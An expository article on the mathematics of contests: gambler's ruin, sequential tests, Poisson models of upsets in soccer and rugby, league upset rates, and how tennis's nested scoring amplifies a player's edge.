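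To have a 95% chance of beating an opponent with unlimited money, a side needs a stake of about 0.75 divided by its edge. That is 15 units for an edge of 0.05 and 75 units for an edge of 0.01. With a small enough stake, a side can be favoured on every bet and still be more likely to lose the contest. For example, a side that wins each bet with probability 0.55 but starts with only 3 units loses more than half the time to one with 1,000. Chess players have long used similar handicaps, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, which is like starting with a smaller stake.

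### Rare, large wins

Many real gambles do not pay even money. Most start-ups fail, for example, so their investors rely on a few very large successes. Whelan extends gambler's ruin to bets that lose one unit or win several, and finds that such payoffs hurt players who have an edge and help those who don't.

His example is a player who starts with 100 units, bets one unit at a time and stops after going broke or tripling the money. He compares bets that gain 1% on average with bets that lose 1%. Every row in a column has the same average gain or loss, so a larger win comes with a lower chance of winning. The middle figure for bets that lose on average comes from an earlier version of the work, Whelan (2025), *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*.

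| Size of a win, compared with a loss | Chance of ruin, average gain of 1% | Chance of ruin, average loss of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13% | 98% |
| Twice as large | 34% | 91% |
| 20 times as large | 64% | 71% |

If even-money bets were fair, the player would go broke 67% of the time. As wins become rarer and larger, both columns approach 67%, so an edge matters less and less.

Bets with larger payouts have higher variance. A bet that wins 20 units or loses one has about 20 times the variance of an even-money bet, so luck is likely to settle the contest before the average gain or loss has built up. This has much the same effect as starting with a smaller stake. A player who starts with 100 units and takes 20-to-1 bets has about the same chance of tripling that stake as a player who starts with 5 units and takes even-money bets with the same average gain per bet.

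The contests are also shorter when the bets pay long odds. In a fair game, a player who starts with 100 units and stops at zero or 400 makes 30,000 even-money bets on average. Whelan finds that the average falls to 934 when the bets pay 99 to 1.

Bold play, small bets and Whelan's results all follow from one principle. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* considers a player whose money changes continuously and who can choose both its average rate of gain and its variance. To have the best chance of reaching a target, the player should make the average gain divided by the variance as large as possible. Doubling an even-money bet doubles the average gain or loss but quadruples the variance, so it halves this ratio. Larger bets therefore hurt a player with an edge, whose ratio is positive, and help a player at a disadvantage, whose negative ratio moves closer to zero.

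A player with an edge can compensate for rare wins by betting less. Whelan compares his results with the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For bets with an average gain of 1%, the Kelly stake is 1% of the player's money at even odds but only 0.05% at 20 to 1. The players in Whelan's example who bet one unit in 100 on 20-to-1 chances therefore start by betting 20 times the Kelly stake. For players without an edge, large payoffs reduce the chance of ruin only up to a point, and that chance rises slightly again when wins become extremely rare. These players would still lose money on average, so they would do better not to play.

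### First to lead by L

Some contests continue until one side is a set number of events ahead. After deuce in a tennis game, for instance, a player must lead by two points to win. This is gambler's ruin with equal stakes, since a side that falls L events behind has lost L units. With a and b both equal to L, the formula simplifies to

1/(1 + rᴸ).

A side that wins each event with probability 0.55 wins 60% of contests that require a lead of two, 73% with a lead of five and 88% with a lead of ten.

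The original seventeenth-century problem was of this type. In the version that Pascal put to Fermat, described in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*, two players have 12 tokens each and throw three dice. Player B wins a token on a total of 11, which can occur in 27 ways, and player A wins one on a total of 14, which can occur in 15 ways. Other totals do not count, so A wins 15 of every 42 decisive throws, or 5 in 14. A must get 12 throws ahead to win the contest and does so about once in 1,160 attempts.

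The simplified formula also has a short proof. For any sequence of events in which the first side wins the contest, turning each win into a loss and each loss into a win gives a sequence of the same length in which the other side wins. The original sequence has L more wins than losses, so it is (p/q)ᴸ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, so the odds that the first side wins the contest are (p/q)ᴸ to 1. The odds are the same however many events the contest lasts, so the favourite is as likely to have won a contest that took 500 events as one that took 50.

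Statisticians use the same rule to decide between two explanations of their data. Suppose an inspector knows that a coin lands heads either 55% or 45% of the time. In the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the inspector calculates after each toss how many times more likely the results so far would be if the coin favoured heads than if it favoured tails. Each head multiplies this ratio by 0.55/0.45 and each tail divides it by the same amount, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. The inspector stops when the ratio is high or low enough, which happens when either heads or tails leads by L.

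With L = 15, the inspector is right 95% of the time and needs an average of 136 tosses. A test with a fixed number of tosses needs about 270 to be as reliable. The sequential test is shorter because it stops early when the results are one-sided and continues when they are close. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

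A lead-by-L contest would therefore identify the better of two players in about half as many events, on average, as a best-of-n contest, but nobody knows in advance how long it will last. If the players are equal, reaching a lead of 15 takes 225 events on average, and some contests last much longer.

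## Why do low-scoring sports have more upsets?

The rules of a best-of-n contest set the number of decisive events, but the rules of soccer set only the length of play, about 90 minutes, so the number of goals varies from match to match. The scoring rate is the average number of scores per match, counting both sides. *On skill and chance in sport* (Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi, 2021) puts it at about three in international soccer, roughly four times that in rugby and about a hundred in netball.

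If each goal is a decisive event, a soccer match is a very short contest because it has so few goals, and the underdog should win fairly often. A simple model of scoring supports this. Real leagues fit the prediction less closely because teams are much more unequal in some sports than in others.

### The Poisson match

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each number of goals when a side is equally likely to score at any moment and earlier goals make no difference. A side that averages m goals scores exactly k of them with probability

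e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!,

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. A side that averages one goal fails to score in 37% of matches, scores once in 37%, scores twice in 18% and does better in the other 8%.

In a Poisson match, each side's score follows a Poisson distribution with its own average, independently of the other side's score. Suppose one side averages two goals and the other averages one. The stronger side wins 1–0 with probability 0.271 × 0.368, or about 10%. Adding the probabilities of all the scores that put it ahead gives it a 61% chance of winning. The match ends in a draw 21% of the time, and the weaker side wins 18% of the time.

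The table keeps one side twice as strong as the other and changes only the scoring rate.

| Average score | Stronger side wins | Draw | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67–0.33 | 38% | 45% | 16% |
| 2–1 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| 4–2 | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| 8–4 | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| 20–10 | 96% | 1% | 3% |

In every row, each goal has a two in three chance of being scored by the stronger side, an edge of 0.17. A Poisson match is therefore like a best-of-n contest in which n is random, and the average lead again grows faster than the standard deviation. When the sides average 2 goals and 1, the average lead is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.7. When they average 20 and 10, the average lead is 10 and the standard deviation is 5.5.

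Scarf, Parma and McHale, in *On outcome uncertainty and scoring rates in sport* (2019), prove that the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty as the scoring rate rises, however small its advantage. If the weaker side averages w goals and the stronger side averages r times as many, their proof shows that the stronger side fails to win with probability at most

exp(−w(√r − 1)²).

Like Hoeffding's bound, this is an upper bound that overestimates the probability. For the 20–10 match it gives 18%, while the true figure is 4%.

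The proof requires the ratio of the two sides' average goals to stay the same. If the stronger side always averaged one goal more than its opponent, extra scoring would help the underdog, who wins 18% of matches when the averages are 2 and 1 but about 40% when they are 20 and 19. A fixed ratio is a natural assumption for longer matches, since doubling the playing time should double both averages. A rule change could alter the ratio if it helped one style of play more than another.

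A single mistake also matters more when scoring is low. *Competitive Balance in Team Sports* (Groot, 2009) compares European soccer with American sports on the number of goals, referees' errors and the use of overtime. In the Poisson match, if a referee wrongly gives the weaker side a goal, its chance of winning rises from 18% to 39% when the expected score is 2–1, but only from 2.6% to 3.9% when it is 20–10.

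### When draws take over

When one side is twice as strong as the other, the underdog's chance of winning is highest, at 18.7%, when matches average about 2.2 goals. It is 18% at three goals per match. Below 2.2 goals the chance falls, reaching 16% at one goal per match, because nearly half of the matches are then draws.

When draws are common, a small increase in scoring gives the underdog more chances to turn a draw into a win. At higher scoring rates, the favourite's extra goals more often cancel the underdog's narrow lead. Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi take 2–1 as the average score in soccer and conclude that the sport's scoring rate roughly maximises uncertainty about the result.

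The scoring rate that gives an underdog the best chance of winning depends on how much weaker it is, as *The trade-off between goals and uncertainty of outcome in professional team sports* (2022) also finds. In the Poisson match, the underdog wins most often when the two teams average a total of 1.6 goals if the favourite is three times as strong, 3.2 if it is one and a half times as strong and about 6 if it is only 1.2 times as strong. Soccer's scoring rate is therefore close to the best for underdogs in fairly unequal matches, but underdogs in closely matched games would win more often if both teams scored more.

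The peak also depends on how draws count. If each draw counts as half a win, the underdog's share of the wins is 29% at three goals per match and 39% at one, and it approaches 50% as scoring falls towards zero. If draws are excluded, its share is 23% at three goals and approaches 33%, its chance of scoring the only goal. If avoiding defeat counts as success, the underdog succeeds 39% of the time at three goals. The upset rate for the same match, with expected goals of two and one, can therefore be 18%, 23%, 29% or 39%, so it is risky to compare studies that treat draws differently.

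### Rugby's rising scores

Scarf, Parma and McHale studied rugby union because its scoring rate has changed so much. The number of scores per match more than doubled between 1960 and 2016, based on 1,366 matches among eight leading national teams. Teams now earn five points for a try, which is grounding the ball behind the opponents' goal line, and two more for converting it with a kick at goal. A penalty kick earns three points, as does a drop goal, which is kicked during open play. Kickers have become more accurate while the goal has stayed the same size, and Scarf, Parma and McHale suggest that the goals are now too wide.

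To see how scoring affects results, researchers estimated the strengths of the 20 teams in the 2015 Rugby World Cup from 942 matches, then simulated the tournament 10,000 times under each of four scoring systems. They defined a surprise as a win by a team whose winning percentage in a simulated league was at least 20 percentage points below its opponent's.

| Scoring system | Surprises, share of matches | Draws | New Zealand wins the tournament |
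|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules and scoring rates | 5.0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| Current rules, scoring rates like those of the 1960s | 8.1% | 4.5% | 40% |
| Only conversions and drop goals count | 9.0% | 11.1% | 46% |
| The same, with half as many successful conversions | 17.2% | 21.3% | 36% |

The second row is the clearest comparison, because it keeps the points system and mainly halves the rate at which teams score. This makes surprises about 60% more common. In the last row, a typical match has about as many scores as a soccer match, and surprises are more than three times as common as under the current rules. New Zealand remains the best team in all four simulations but wins less often.

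The simulation assumes that scores are independent and follow a Poisson distribution. It shows how large the effect would be in rugby if those assumptions hold, but does not test them. Actual scores in several decades varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts, with more very low and very high totals. According to the paper, teams would also probably play differently if penalties no longer counted, and try to score more tries.

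### Good days, bad days and alternating scores

One reason for the extra variation is that a team may be better on some days than on others. Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi allow for this by letting each side's average vary from match to match, which gives a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson one. They find that this weakens the effect of the scoring rate.

Even very high scoring does not make the favourite almost certain to win if the teams' performance varies enough from match to match. Suppose one side is twice as strong on average, but each side's scoring average varies independently between matches, with a standard deviation of 40% of its usual value. The weaker side then wins about 20% of matches when the average score is 2–1, and its chance levels off at about 12% as scoring becomes very high. If the standard deviation is 20% instead, it wins less than 1% of very high-scoring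 matches. A bad day affects all of a team's chances to score, so its goals are not independent trials, and playing for longer on the same day cannot average out the effect.

In netball, the two teams' scores depend on each other in a different way. The teams take turns restarting play after a goal, and at the highest level the restarting team scores next about 75% of the time. The two scores therefore tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.46 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one).

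Goals that both sides are sure to get do not affect the result. If both sides in a 2–1 Poisson match receive the same number of extra goals, the scoring rate rises but each side's chance of winning stays the same. Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi calculate how strongly the scores must be correlated for a higher-scoring match to be as uncertain as that 2–1 match. A six-goal match needs a correlation of about 0.5, and by the same formula a hundred-goal match needs 0.97. They attribute netball's uncertain results largely to its alternating scores, but netball's correlation of 0.46 is far too low to offset a hundred goals. Netball teams would also have to be fairly evenly matched for upsets to be common.

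In netball, it makes more sense to treat a failure to score from a restart as the decisive event. Suppose each team has 50 restarts, and team A scores from 80% of its own while team B scores from 70%. Whenever a team fails, the other team scores. The average result is 55–45, but it depends on only about 25 failures, 15 of them by team B. Team A wins about 85% of these matches and loses 10%. In a Poisson match with the same average scores, team A would win 83% and lose 15%. Alternating restarts therefore help the favourite slightly when the average score stays the same. There are fewer decisive events, but the favourite's edge on each one is twice as large as its edge on each goal.

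Australian rules football has about 24 goals per match, and Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi found no sign that one team's goals made the other's more likely. Yet their model, fitted to results since 1997, picked the right winner only about 70% of the time. The teams were so evenly matched that few differed reliably in strength from the model's reference team. The league limits clubs' spending on salaries and gives weaker clubs earlier choices of new players. The researchers speculate that a high-scoring sport needs such measures to keep its results uncertain and that soccer can do without them, though they note that the evidence on whether these measures work is mixed.

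### Upset rates in five leagues

Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, in *Parity and Predictability of Competitions* (2006), measured upsets in more than 300,000 games. They treated the team with the worse record so far that season as the underdog. They left out games between teams with equal records or no record yet, and counted a tie as half a win for each side.

| League | Seasons | Upset rate |
|---|---|---|
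| English top-division soccer | 1888–2005 | 0.452 |
| Major League Baseball | 1901–2005 | 0.441 |
| National Hockey League | 1917–2004 | 0.414 |
| National Basketball Association | 1946–2005 | 0.365 |
| National Football League (American football) | 1922–2004 | 0.364 |

The sports with the highest and lowest scoring rates mostly fit the prediction that low-scoring sports have more upsets. Soccer has the lowest scoring rate and the highest upset rate, while basketball, with over a hundred scores per game, has one of the lowest upset rates.

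The definition counts some results that few people would call upsets, such as a team with 49 wins and 50 losses beating a team with 50 wins and 49 losses. But when Ben-Naim and colleagues left out games between teams with similar records, the upset rate changed by less than 0.005 on average. Leaving out the first half of each season, when records are weak evidence of ability, changed it by less than 0.007.

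They also found that ignoring ties changed the rates by at most 0.02, which is enough to affect the order. About 24.6% of the soccer matches were ties, and without them soccer's upset rate would be about 0.436, slightly below baseball's. Soccer ranks above baseball only when each tie counts as half a win for the underdog.

Their figures also leave out home advantage. A team with a slightly worse record may be the real favourite at home, but its win still counts as an upset. This probably matters most in basketball. According to *How often does the best team win?*, a home team has a 62% chance of beating an equal opponent in basketball, compared with 59% in American football, 55.5% in hockey and 54% in baseball.

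That study's betting odds from 2006 to 2016, with home advantage removed, imply that the weaker team in a typical pairing has a 44% chance of winning in baseball, 43% in hockey, 36% in American football and 33% in basketball. The four leagues rank in almost the same order as in the older study, although the methods and most of the seasons are different.

Ben-Naim and colleagues also estimated upset rates from final standings. They simulated leagues in which the team with the worse record won each game with a fixed probability, and chose the probability that best reproduced the actual spread of winning percentages. This method adjusts for season length, which differed widely: a baseball team played about 155 games a season and an American football team only 14. The estimates run from 0.459 in soccer to 0.309 in American football and rank the sports in the same order as the measured rates.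 They are lower than the measured rates in the more predictable sports, by about 0.05 in basketball and American football.

Upsets became more common in American football over the 40 years to 2005 and less common in English soccer over the 60 years to 2005. The paper attributes the rise in American football to revenue sharing and the league's system for distributing new players, and suggests that the rich clubs in English soccer had been getting richer. Such changes would make teams more or less equal without changing the scoring rate.

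### Twelve international sports

In *Why is soccer so popular*, Vicente, Alleck and colleagues (2024) compared 12 team sports using results from men's World Cups and Olympic tournaments. They ranked national teams by their performance in earlier tournaments and called a team weak if it ranked well below its opponent. Their underdog score is the share of these unequal matches that the weak team won or drew.

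| Sport | Underdog score | Goals or points per team per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Water polo | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Soccer | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Field hockey | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Ice hockey | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Basketball | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Volleyball | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Handball | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Futsal (indoor soccer) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Cricket | 0.15 | not given |
| Lacrosse | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rugby | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Roller hockey | 0.05 | 0.20 |

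The three sports with the lowest scoring rates have the second, third and fourth highest underdog scores, but the pattern does not continue across the other sports. Water polo has the highest underdog score, although its teams score about 19 times as often per minute as soccer teams. Basketball has far more scoring than rugby and also more underdog success. Across all the sports, Vicente and colleagues found slightly less underdog success where scoring was less frequent, a weak correlation that was the opposite of what they expected.

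Part of the explanation is how weak teams were defined. In soccer, a team counted as weak if it ranked more than seven places below its opponent, while in water polo the threshold was two and a half places. Each threshold was the typical gap between opponents in that sport, which is smaller when fewer teams take part. A water polo team three places below its opponent therefore counted as weak, though it may have been nearly as good.

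Counting draws as successes for the underdog also raises soccer's upset rate but not basketball's, because basketball has no draws. In the Poisson match where the teams average two goals and one, the weaker side avoids defeat 39% of the time, and more than half of those results are draws.

The scores also depend on how much weight the rankings give to older tournaments. The table weights all earlier tournaments equally. If only the most recent one counts, soccer's score falls to 0.22, water polo's to 0.32 and basketball's to 0.16. In the paper's statistical tests, soccer's score was significantly higher than those of cricket, lacrosse, rugby and roller hockey, but not significantly higher than basketball's. The data therefore support a large difference between soccer and rugby but are weak evidence for the exact order near the top.

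Rugby also has few upsets partly because its national teams are so unequal. In Scarf, Parma and McHale's simulated league, New Zealand won 93% of its matches and Uruguay won 8%. Uruguay would have a better chance if scoring were lower, but would still lose most of its matches.

### Scoring rate and inequality

We cannot tell from match results alone whether a team that wins 67% of its games has a large advantage on each score or a small advantage over many scores. *How often does the best team win?* finds that, compared with baseball, team strengths vary 3.6 times as widely in basketball, 3.1 times in American football and 1.3 times in hockey. But it measures strength by the chance of winning a whole game, so these figures already include the effect of the scoring rate.

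The rule from best-of-n contests can roughly separate the effect of the better team's edge from the effect of the number of scores. The team's chance of winning depends on 2a√n, where a is again its edge on each score and n is the number of scores. The table combines the chances of winning from the betting study with approximate scoring rates to estimate a.

| League | Better team wins a typical pairing | Scores per game, both teams | Edge on each score |
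|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 67% | 110 | 0.02 |
| American football | 64% | 8 | 0.06 |
| Hockey | 57% | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| Baseball | 56% | 9 | 0.025 |

Of the four sports, basketball gives the better team the smallest edge on each score, but its games are predictable because they have so many scores. If a basketball game ended after eight scores, the better team would win only about 55% of the time. American football has slightly fewer scores than baseball has runs, but its games are predictable because the better team has a much larger edge on each score. These figures are rough because they treat all scores as equal and independent.

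Baseball has more upsets than hockey despite its higher scoring rate. Based on the same calculation, one possible explanation is that the better baseball team has a smaller edge on each run. But runs also come in bunches, since one home run can score as many as four. If nine runs are worth about five independent events, baseball's edge per event rises to 0.034, which is close to hockey's. In that case, baseball has more upsets mainly because it has fewer decisive events than runs.

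Pitchers probably also contribute to baseball's upsets. A team rotates its starting pitchers, who vary in ability, so its chances change from one game to the next. *How often does the best team win?* finds about twice as much of this variation in baseball as in hockey and suggests pitching as the cause. When a team with a poor record starts its best pitcher against an opponent's weakest, it may be the real favourite, but Ben-Naim and colleagues would still count its win as an upset.

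Soccer shows how much gaps in strength between teams matter, because these gaps differ between domestic and international matches while the scoring rate is similar. In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) estimated the typical gap between opponents in several sports, measured in levels. A player or team one level better than its opponent wins 73% of the time. The gap was 1.73 levels in men's international soccer and 1.01 in American professional basketball. If teams met at random, gaps of that size would produce upset rates of roughly 25% in international soccer and 33% in basketball.

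By this measure international soccer has fewer upsets than basketball, although teams score far less often. Jerdee and Newman removed draws from the data, and many weak soccer teams avoid defeat by drawing. Even so, international soccer's 25% is far below the figure of about 44% for English league soccer without ties. The difference is too large for the scoring rate to explain, and probably arises because international soccer includes matches between very strong and very weak national teams.

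### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 men's soccer World Cup had 48 teams instead of 32, and critics expected the weaker field to produce more one-sided matches. *Larger World Cup led to predictions of lopsided affairs* (Azzoni, 2026) reports that the average goal difference after 24 matches was about the same as in 2022. *Μουντιάλ 2026* (Belias, 2026) reports that the opening days had more draws than those of any earlier World Cup.

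Cape Verde held Spain to 0–0 in one of those draws, and *The greatest World Cup upsets... ever!* (Flanagan and Hayward, 2026) now lists the match. Only wins count as upsets here, but a draw is often the best result a very weak team can realistically hope for. If Spain averaged three goals in such matches and Cape Verde half a goal, Cape Verde would draw about 10% of them and win about 4%. Norway went further and beat Brazil in July, and *Historisch! Das waren die größten Sensationssiege* (Kovaricek, 2026) places that win alongside the biggest surprises in the tournament's history. Lists like these show that upsets happen but not how often, because they leave out the matches that favourites won.

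Scoring also rose. Xinhua's *FIFA World Cup group stage in numbers* (2026) counted 215 goals in the 72 group matches, or 2.99 per match, compared with 172 in all 64 matches in 2022, or 2.69 per match. In a Poisson model where one side is twice as strong as the other, that increase would lower the share of draws from 23% to 21% and change the underdog's chance of winning by less than half a percentage point. Any large change in the number of upsets between the two tournaments would therefore have to come mainly from differences in the teams that took part.

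## Does nested scoring, as in tennis, help the better player?

A soccer match adds up each side's goals, while tennis groups points into games, games into sets and sets into a match, so the player who wins more points can still lose. Nested scoring turns a small edge on each point into a much larger edge in the match. A simple count of points might favour the better player even more, depending on how many points the two formats use and how strongly the players serve.

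### From a point to a game

One player serves throughout a game and wins it by taking at least four points with a lead of at least two. Let p be the server's chance of winning each point and q = 1 − p. The server wins 4–0 with probability p⁴. To win 4–1, the server must lose exactly one of the first four points and win the fifth, which has probability 4p⁴q. A 4–2 win has probability 10p⁴q², because the two losses can fall in ten ways among the first five points. The remaining route goes through 3–3, or deuce, which has probability 20p³q³. From there a player needs a lead of two, and the lead-by-L formula gives the server a chance of p²/(p² + q²). The server's total chance is

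p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²) + 20p³q³ · p²/(p² + q²).

A server who wins each point with probability p = 0.55 wins 44.2% of games before deuce. Another 30.3% of games reach deuce, and the server wins 59.9% of those, which adds 18.2 percentage points. The server therefore wins 62.3% of games.

The formula fits real matches fairly well. *Probability of Winning at Tennis I. Theory and Data* (Newton and Keller, 2005) compares it with the results of the semifinalists at two major tournaments in 2002. Pete Sampras won 73% of his service points at the US Open. From that, the formula predicts that he would win 93% of his service games, and he won 95%. Justine Henin won 59% of her service points at Wimbledon. The formula predicts 71% of service games, and she won 73%. The largest miss was for Amélie Mauresmo at Wimbledon, who won 88% of her service games against a predicted 81%. The formula assumes that points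 are independent, which is only approximately true.

### From a game to a match

A player wins a set by taking six games with a lead of at least two, or by winning 7–5. At 6–6 the players usually play a tiebreak, which is won by the first player to reach at least seven points with a lead of at least two. The table is for a player who wins 55% of points, whether serving or receiving.

| Level | Chance of winning | Edge |
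|---|---|---|
| Point | 55.0% | 0.05 |
| Game | 62.3% | 0.12 |
| Set | 81.5% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-three match | 91.0% | 0.41 |
| Best-of-five match | 95.3% | 0.45 |

Players win more points when they serve. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *"Game, Set, Match" Double Delight Watching a Grand Slam Tennis Match*, consider a match in which one player wins 60% of points on serve and the other wins 55%. The better player therefore wins 45% of points when receiving, or about 52.5% overall. This player wins 66.9% of sets and 79.5% of best-of-five matches. Newton and Keller prove that serving first gives neither player an advantage in the set or the match.

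### The S-shaped curve

A graph of a player's chance of winning a game against their chance of winning a point is S-shaped. The curve crosses the diagonal at one half, where the two chances are equal. To the right it lies above the diagonal, so the favourite is more likely to win a game than a point, and to the left it lies below. The curve flattens at both ends. For example, a player who wins 90% of points already wins almost every game, so winning more points barely raises their chance of winning a game.

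Peña and colleagues note that engineers know the same curve from reliability theory, the study of how often machines fail. The curve appears in any system with at least two independent, equally reliable parts, provided that every part matters and fixing a part never makes the system worse. Similarly, winning an extra point in a tennis game never hurts the player who wins it.

The steepness of the middle of the curve equals the average margin of victory between two equal players. A best-of-three contest between equals ends 2–0 half the time and 2–1 the other half, so the average margin is 1.5. An edge of 0.01 on each event therefore becomes an edge of 0.015 in the contest.

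The rule follows from the mirror-image argument used for gambler's ruin. A sequence that the favourite wins by m events is (p/q)ᵐ times as likely as the same sequence with wins and losses swapped. If the edge is small, the favourite wins a contest that ends with a margin of m with probability of about one half plus m times the edge. Averaging over all possible margins gives the rule.

The average margin in a tennis game between equal players is 2.5 points, so a game multiplies a small edge on each point by 2.5. A set multiplies the edge on each game by about 2.9, and a best-of-five match multiplies the edge on each set by about 1.9. Together, the three layers multiply the edge on each point by about 13. A player with a 51% chance of winning every point wins about 63% of best-of-five matches.

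### Nested scoring against a flat count

In a flat count, every point has the same weight and the player with more points wins. The simplest nested system to compare with this is best-of-three at every layer, where a game is the best of three points, a set is the best of three games, and so on. With four layers, the contest has up to 81 points.

| Layers | Possible points | Average points needed | Edge under nested scoring | Edge under a flat count of all possible points |
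|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 27 | 15.6 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 81 | 39.1 | 0.050 | 0.072 |

The edge on each point is 0.01 in every row. With four layers, nested scoring multiplies it by five, while a flat count of 81 points multiplies it by seven. Nested scoring does less because a narrow win in a game or set counts as much as a decisive one. If the players completed all 81 points, one of them could win with only 16, by taking two of the three contests at each layer and no points anywhere else. Under nested scoring, unlike a flat count, the winner sometimes has fewer points than the loser, which reduces the winner's average margin and therefore the multiplier.

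But nested contests can finish early, because players skip the third point, game or set when one of them leads 2–0. Two equal players therefore need only about 39 points on average to complete the four-layer contest. A flat count of 39 points also turns an edge of 0.01 into one of 0.050. Nested scoring thus favours the better player less than a flat count with the same maximum length, but about as much as one with the same average length.

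Tennis scoring compares even better with a flat count of points when the serve makes no difference. A player who has a 55% chance of winning each point wins a best-of-five match 95% of the time, and the match lasts about 221 points on average. A flat count needs about 270 points to be as reliable, or about 247 on average if play stops once the trailing player can no longer catch up. Tennis uses fewer points because one-sided matches end after three sets.

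### How efficient is tennis scoring?

In 1984 Roger Miles developed a theory of how efficiently different scoring systems identify the better player, assuming that points are independent. He treated a scoring system as a statistical test of which player is better. His standard of comparison was the lead-by-L contest, or Wald's sequential test, because it needs the fewest points on average. A scoring system's efficiency is the average length of the equally reliable lead-by-L contest divided by the system's own average length. *A General Measure for the Relative Efficiency of Any Two Scoring Systems* (2015) set out to extend his theory to a wider range of games.

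For a player who wins 55% of all points, a contest that ends when one player leads by 15 points is as reliable as a best-of-five match, but takes 136 points on average instead of 221. The match is therefore about 61% efficient. A single game is 92% efficient, so most of the inefficiency comes from grouping games into sets and sets into a match. A flat race, won by the first player to reach 136 points, is only 54% efficient. *A stochastic analysis of scoring systems* (Pollard, 1986) also finds tennis inefficient compared with a sequential test that uses pairs of points, one on each player's serve.

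Peña and colleagues instead measure efficiency by comparing each system with an imaginary one that always picks the better player, and averaging the result over a range of possible abilities. This measure doesn't account for length, so they report the number of points separately. A tennis game is about as good as a best-of-nine contest at picking the better player, but it is shorter, averaging 6.75 points between equal players compared with 7.54 for the best-of-nine.

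They also find that the closest match to best-of-five-set tennis, using games without sets, is a best-of-45 contest in which, at 22–22, a player must get two games ahead to win. If both players win half the points on their own serve, tennis averages 272 points and the alternative 277. If both win 90% of points on serve, tennis averages 287 points and the alternative 3,094, because it takes so long for either player to get two games ahead. Wimbledon had a similar rule for final sets in 2010, when John Isner beat Nicolas Mahut 70–68 in the fifth.

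Tiebreaks prevent such matches, but they let a few points decide a set. Peña and colleagues find that if a single deciding game replaces the two-game lead, with a coin toss to choose the server, the contest may need up to 231 games to be as reliable as tennis. Their estimate gives a lot of weight to extremely strong servers. With more moderate servers, up to 69 games are enough.

### Why the serve matters

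The comparison between tennis and a flat count changes when both players serve well. The table compares Newton and Keller's results for best-of-five matches with a flat count of 250 points, roughly the length of such a match, with half the points on each player's serve. In every row, the better player's chance of winning a point on serve is 0.1 higher than the opponent's.

| Chance of winning a point on serve, better player and opponent | Better player wins tennis match | Better player wins flat count |
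|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 95% | 94% |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 94% | 95% |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 91% | 99% |

When serves are weak, tennis scoring and a flat count of points are about equally reliable. Stronger serves make a flat count more reliable, because each point is more predictable once we know who is serving, but they make tennis scoring less reliable, because most points the receiver wins come in games the receiver loses and so don't affect the set score. A receiver who wins 20% of points wins the server's game about 2% of the time. One who wins 30% of points is much better but still loses nine games in ten. When two players each win 80% of points on serve, more than three quarters of their sets go to a tiebreak, so very few of their games are decisive.

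The climate modeller Chris Hope also found more upsets under normal tennis scoring than in a race to a fixed number of points. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Quiet please* (2018) says he simulated each match 100,000 times under both systems. The race was to 151 points for men and 91 for women, with the players taking turns to serve six points at a time. A man with a strong serve beat one with an exceptional serve 23.3% of the time under normal scoring and 15.7% in the race. For women, whose serves win fewer points, the figures were 26.7% and 23.5%.

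The men's race can last 300 points, about as long as a five-set match. Most matches finish sooner, so Hope's flat format also gives the better player more points to pull ahead. The extra points explain only a small part of his result for men. Increasing the length from 255 points to 300 would raise the ratio of average lead to random spread by 8%, but lowering the upset rate from 23.3% to 15.7% requires raising that ratio by 38%.

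The largest proportional effect was in very unequal matches. A man with a moderate serve beat an exceptional server 1.3% of the time under normal scoring, about six times as often as in the race (0.2%).

### Winning with fewer points

In about 4.5% of men's professional tennis matches, the winner won fewer points than his opponent. *Incentives in Best of N Contests* (Wright, Rodenberg and Sackmann, 2013) found this rate in more than 61,000 matches over 21 years. *Winning tennis matches with fewer points or games than the opponent* found almost the same rate, 4.41%, in men's matches from 2012 to 2017, and 3.24% in women's matches. That paper suggests that women's matches were more one-sided on average, so fewer were close enough for the loser to win more points.

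Inpredictable's *Tennis matches and luck* cites a higher figure of 7.5% for men. That count may be based on a different definition, because Tennis Abstract's *Roger Federer, Lottery Winner* gives 4.5% for winners who won fewer points than their opponents and 7.2% for winners with a dominance ratio below 1. A ratio below 1 means that the winner won a smaller share of return points than the opponent did.

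These results nearly always come from close matches. In Inpredictable's data from the men's tour, players who won between 50% and 51% of the points won only 65% of best-of-three matches. Those with 51% to 52% won 87%, and those with 53% to 54% won 99%. In nearly one men's match in ten, neither player wins more than 51% of the points, according to Tennis Abstract's *A New Way of Looking at Lottery Matches*. Nested scoring therefore matters most when the players are almost level on points.

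There are extreme exceptions, in which a player wins the match with fewer than half the points. Juan-Martín Aranguren beat Carlos Berlocq 6–3, 0–6, 6–4 in 2010 with 44.4% of the points. He lost many points in the second set, but a heavy loss there still counted as only one set. Federer once beat Borna Ćorić with 95 of the 202 points, and won fewer points than Ćorić even in the two sets he took.

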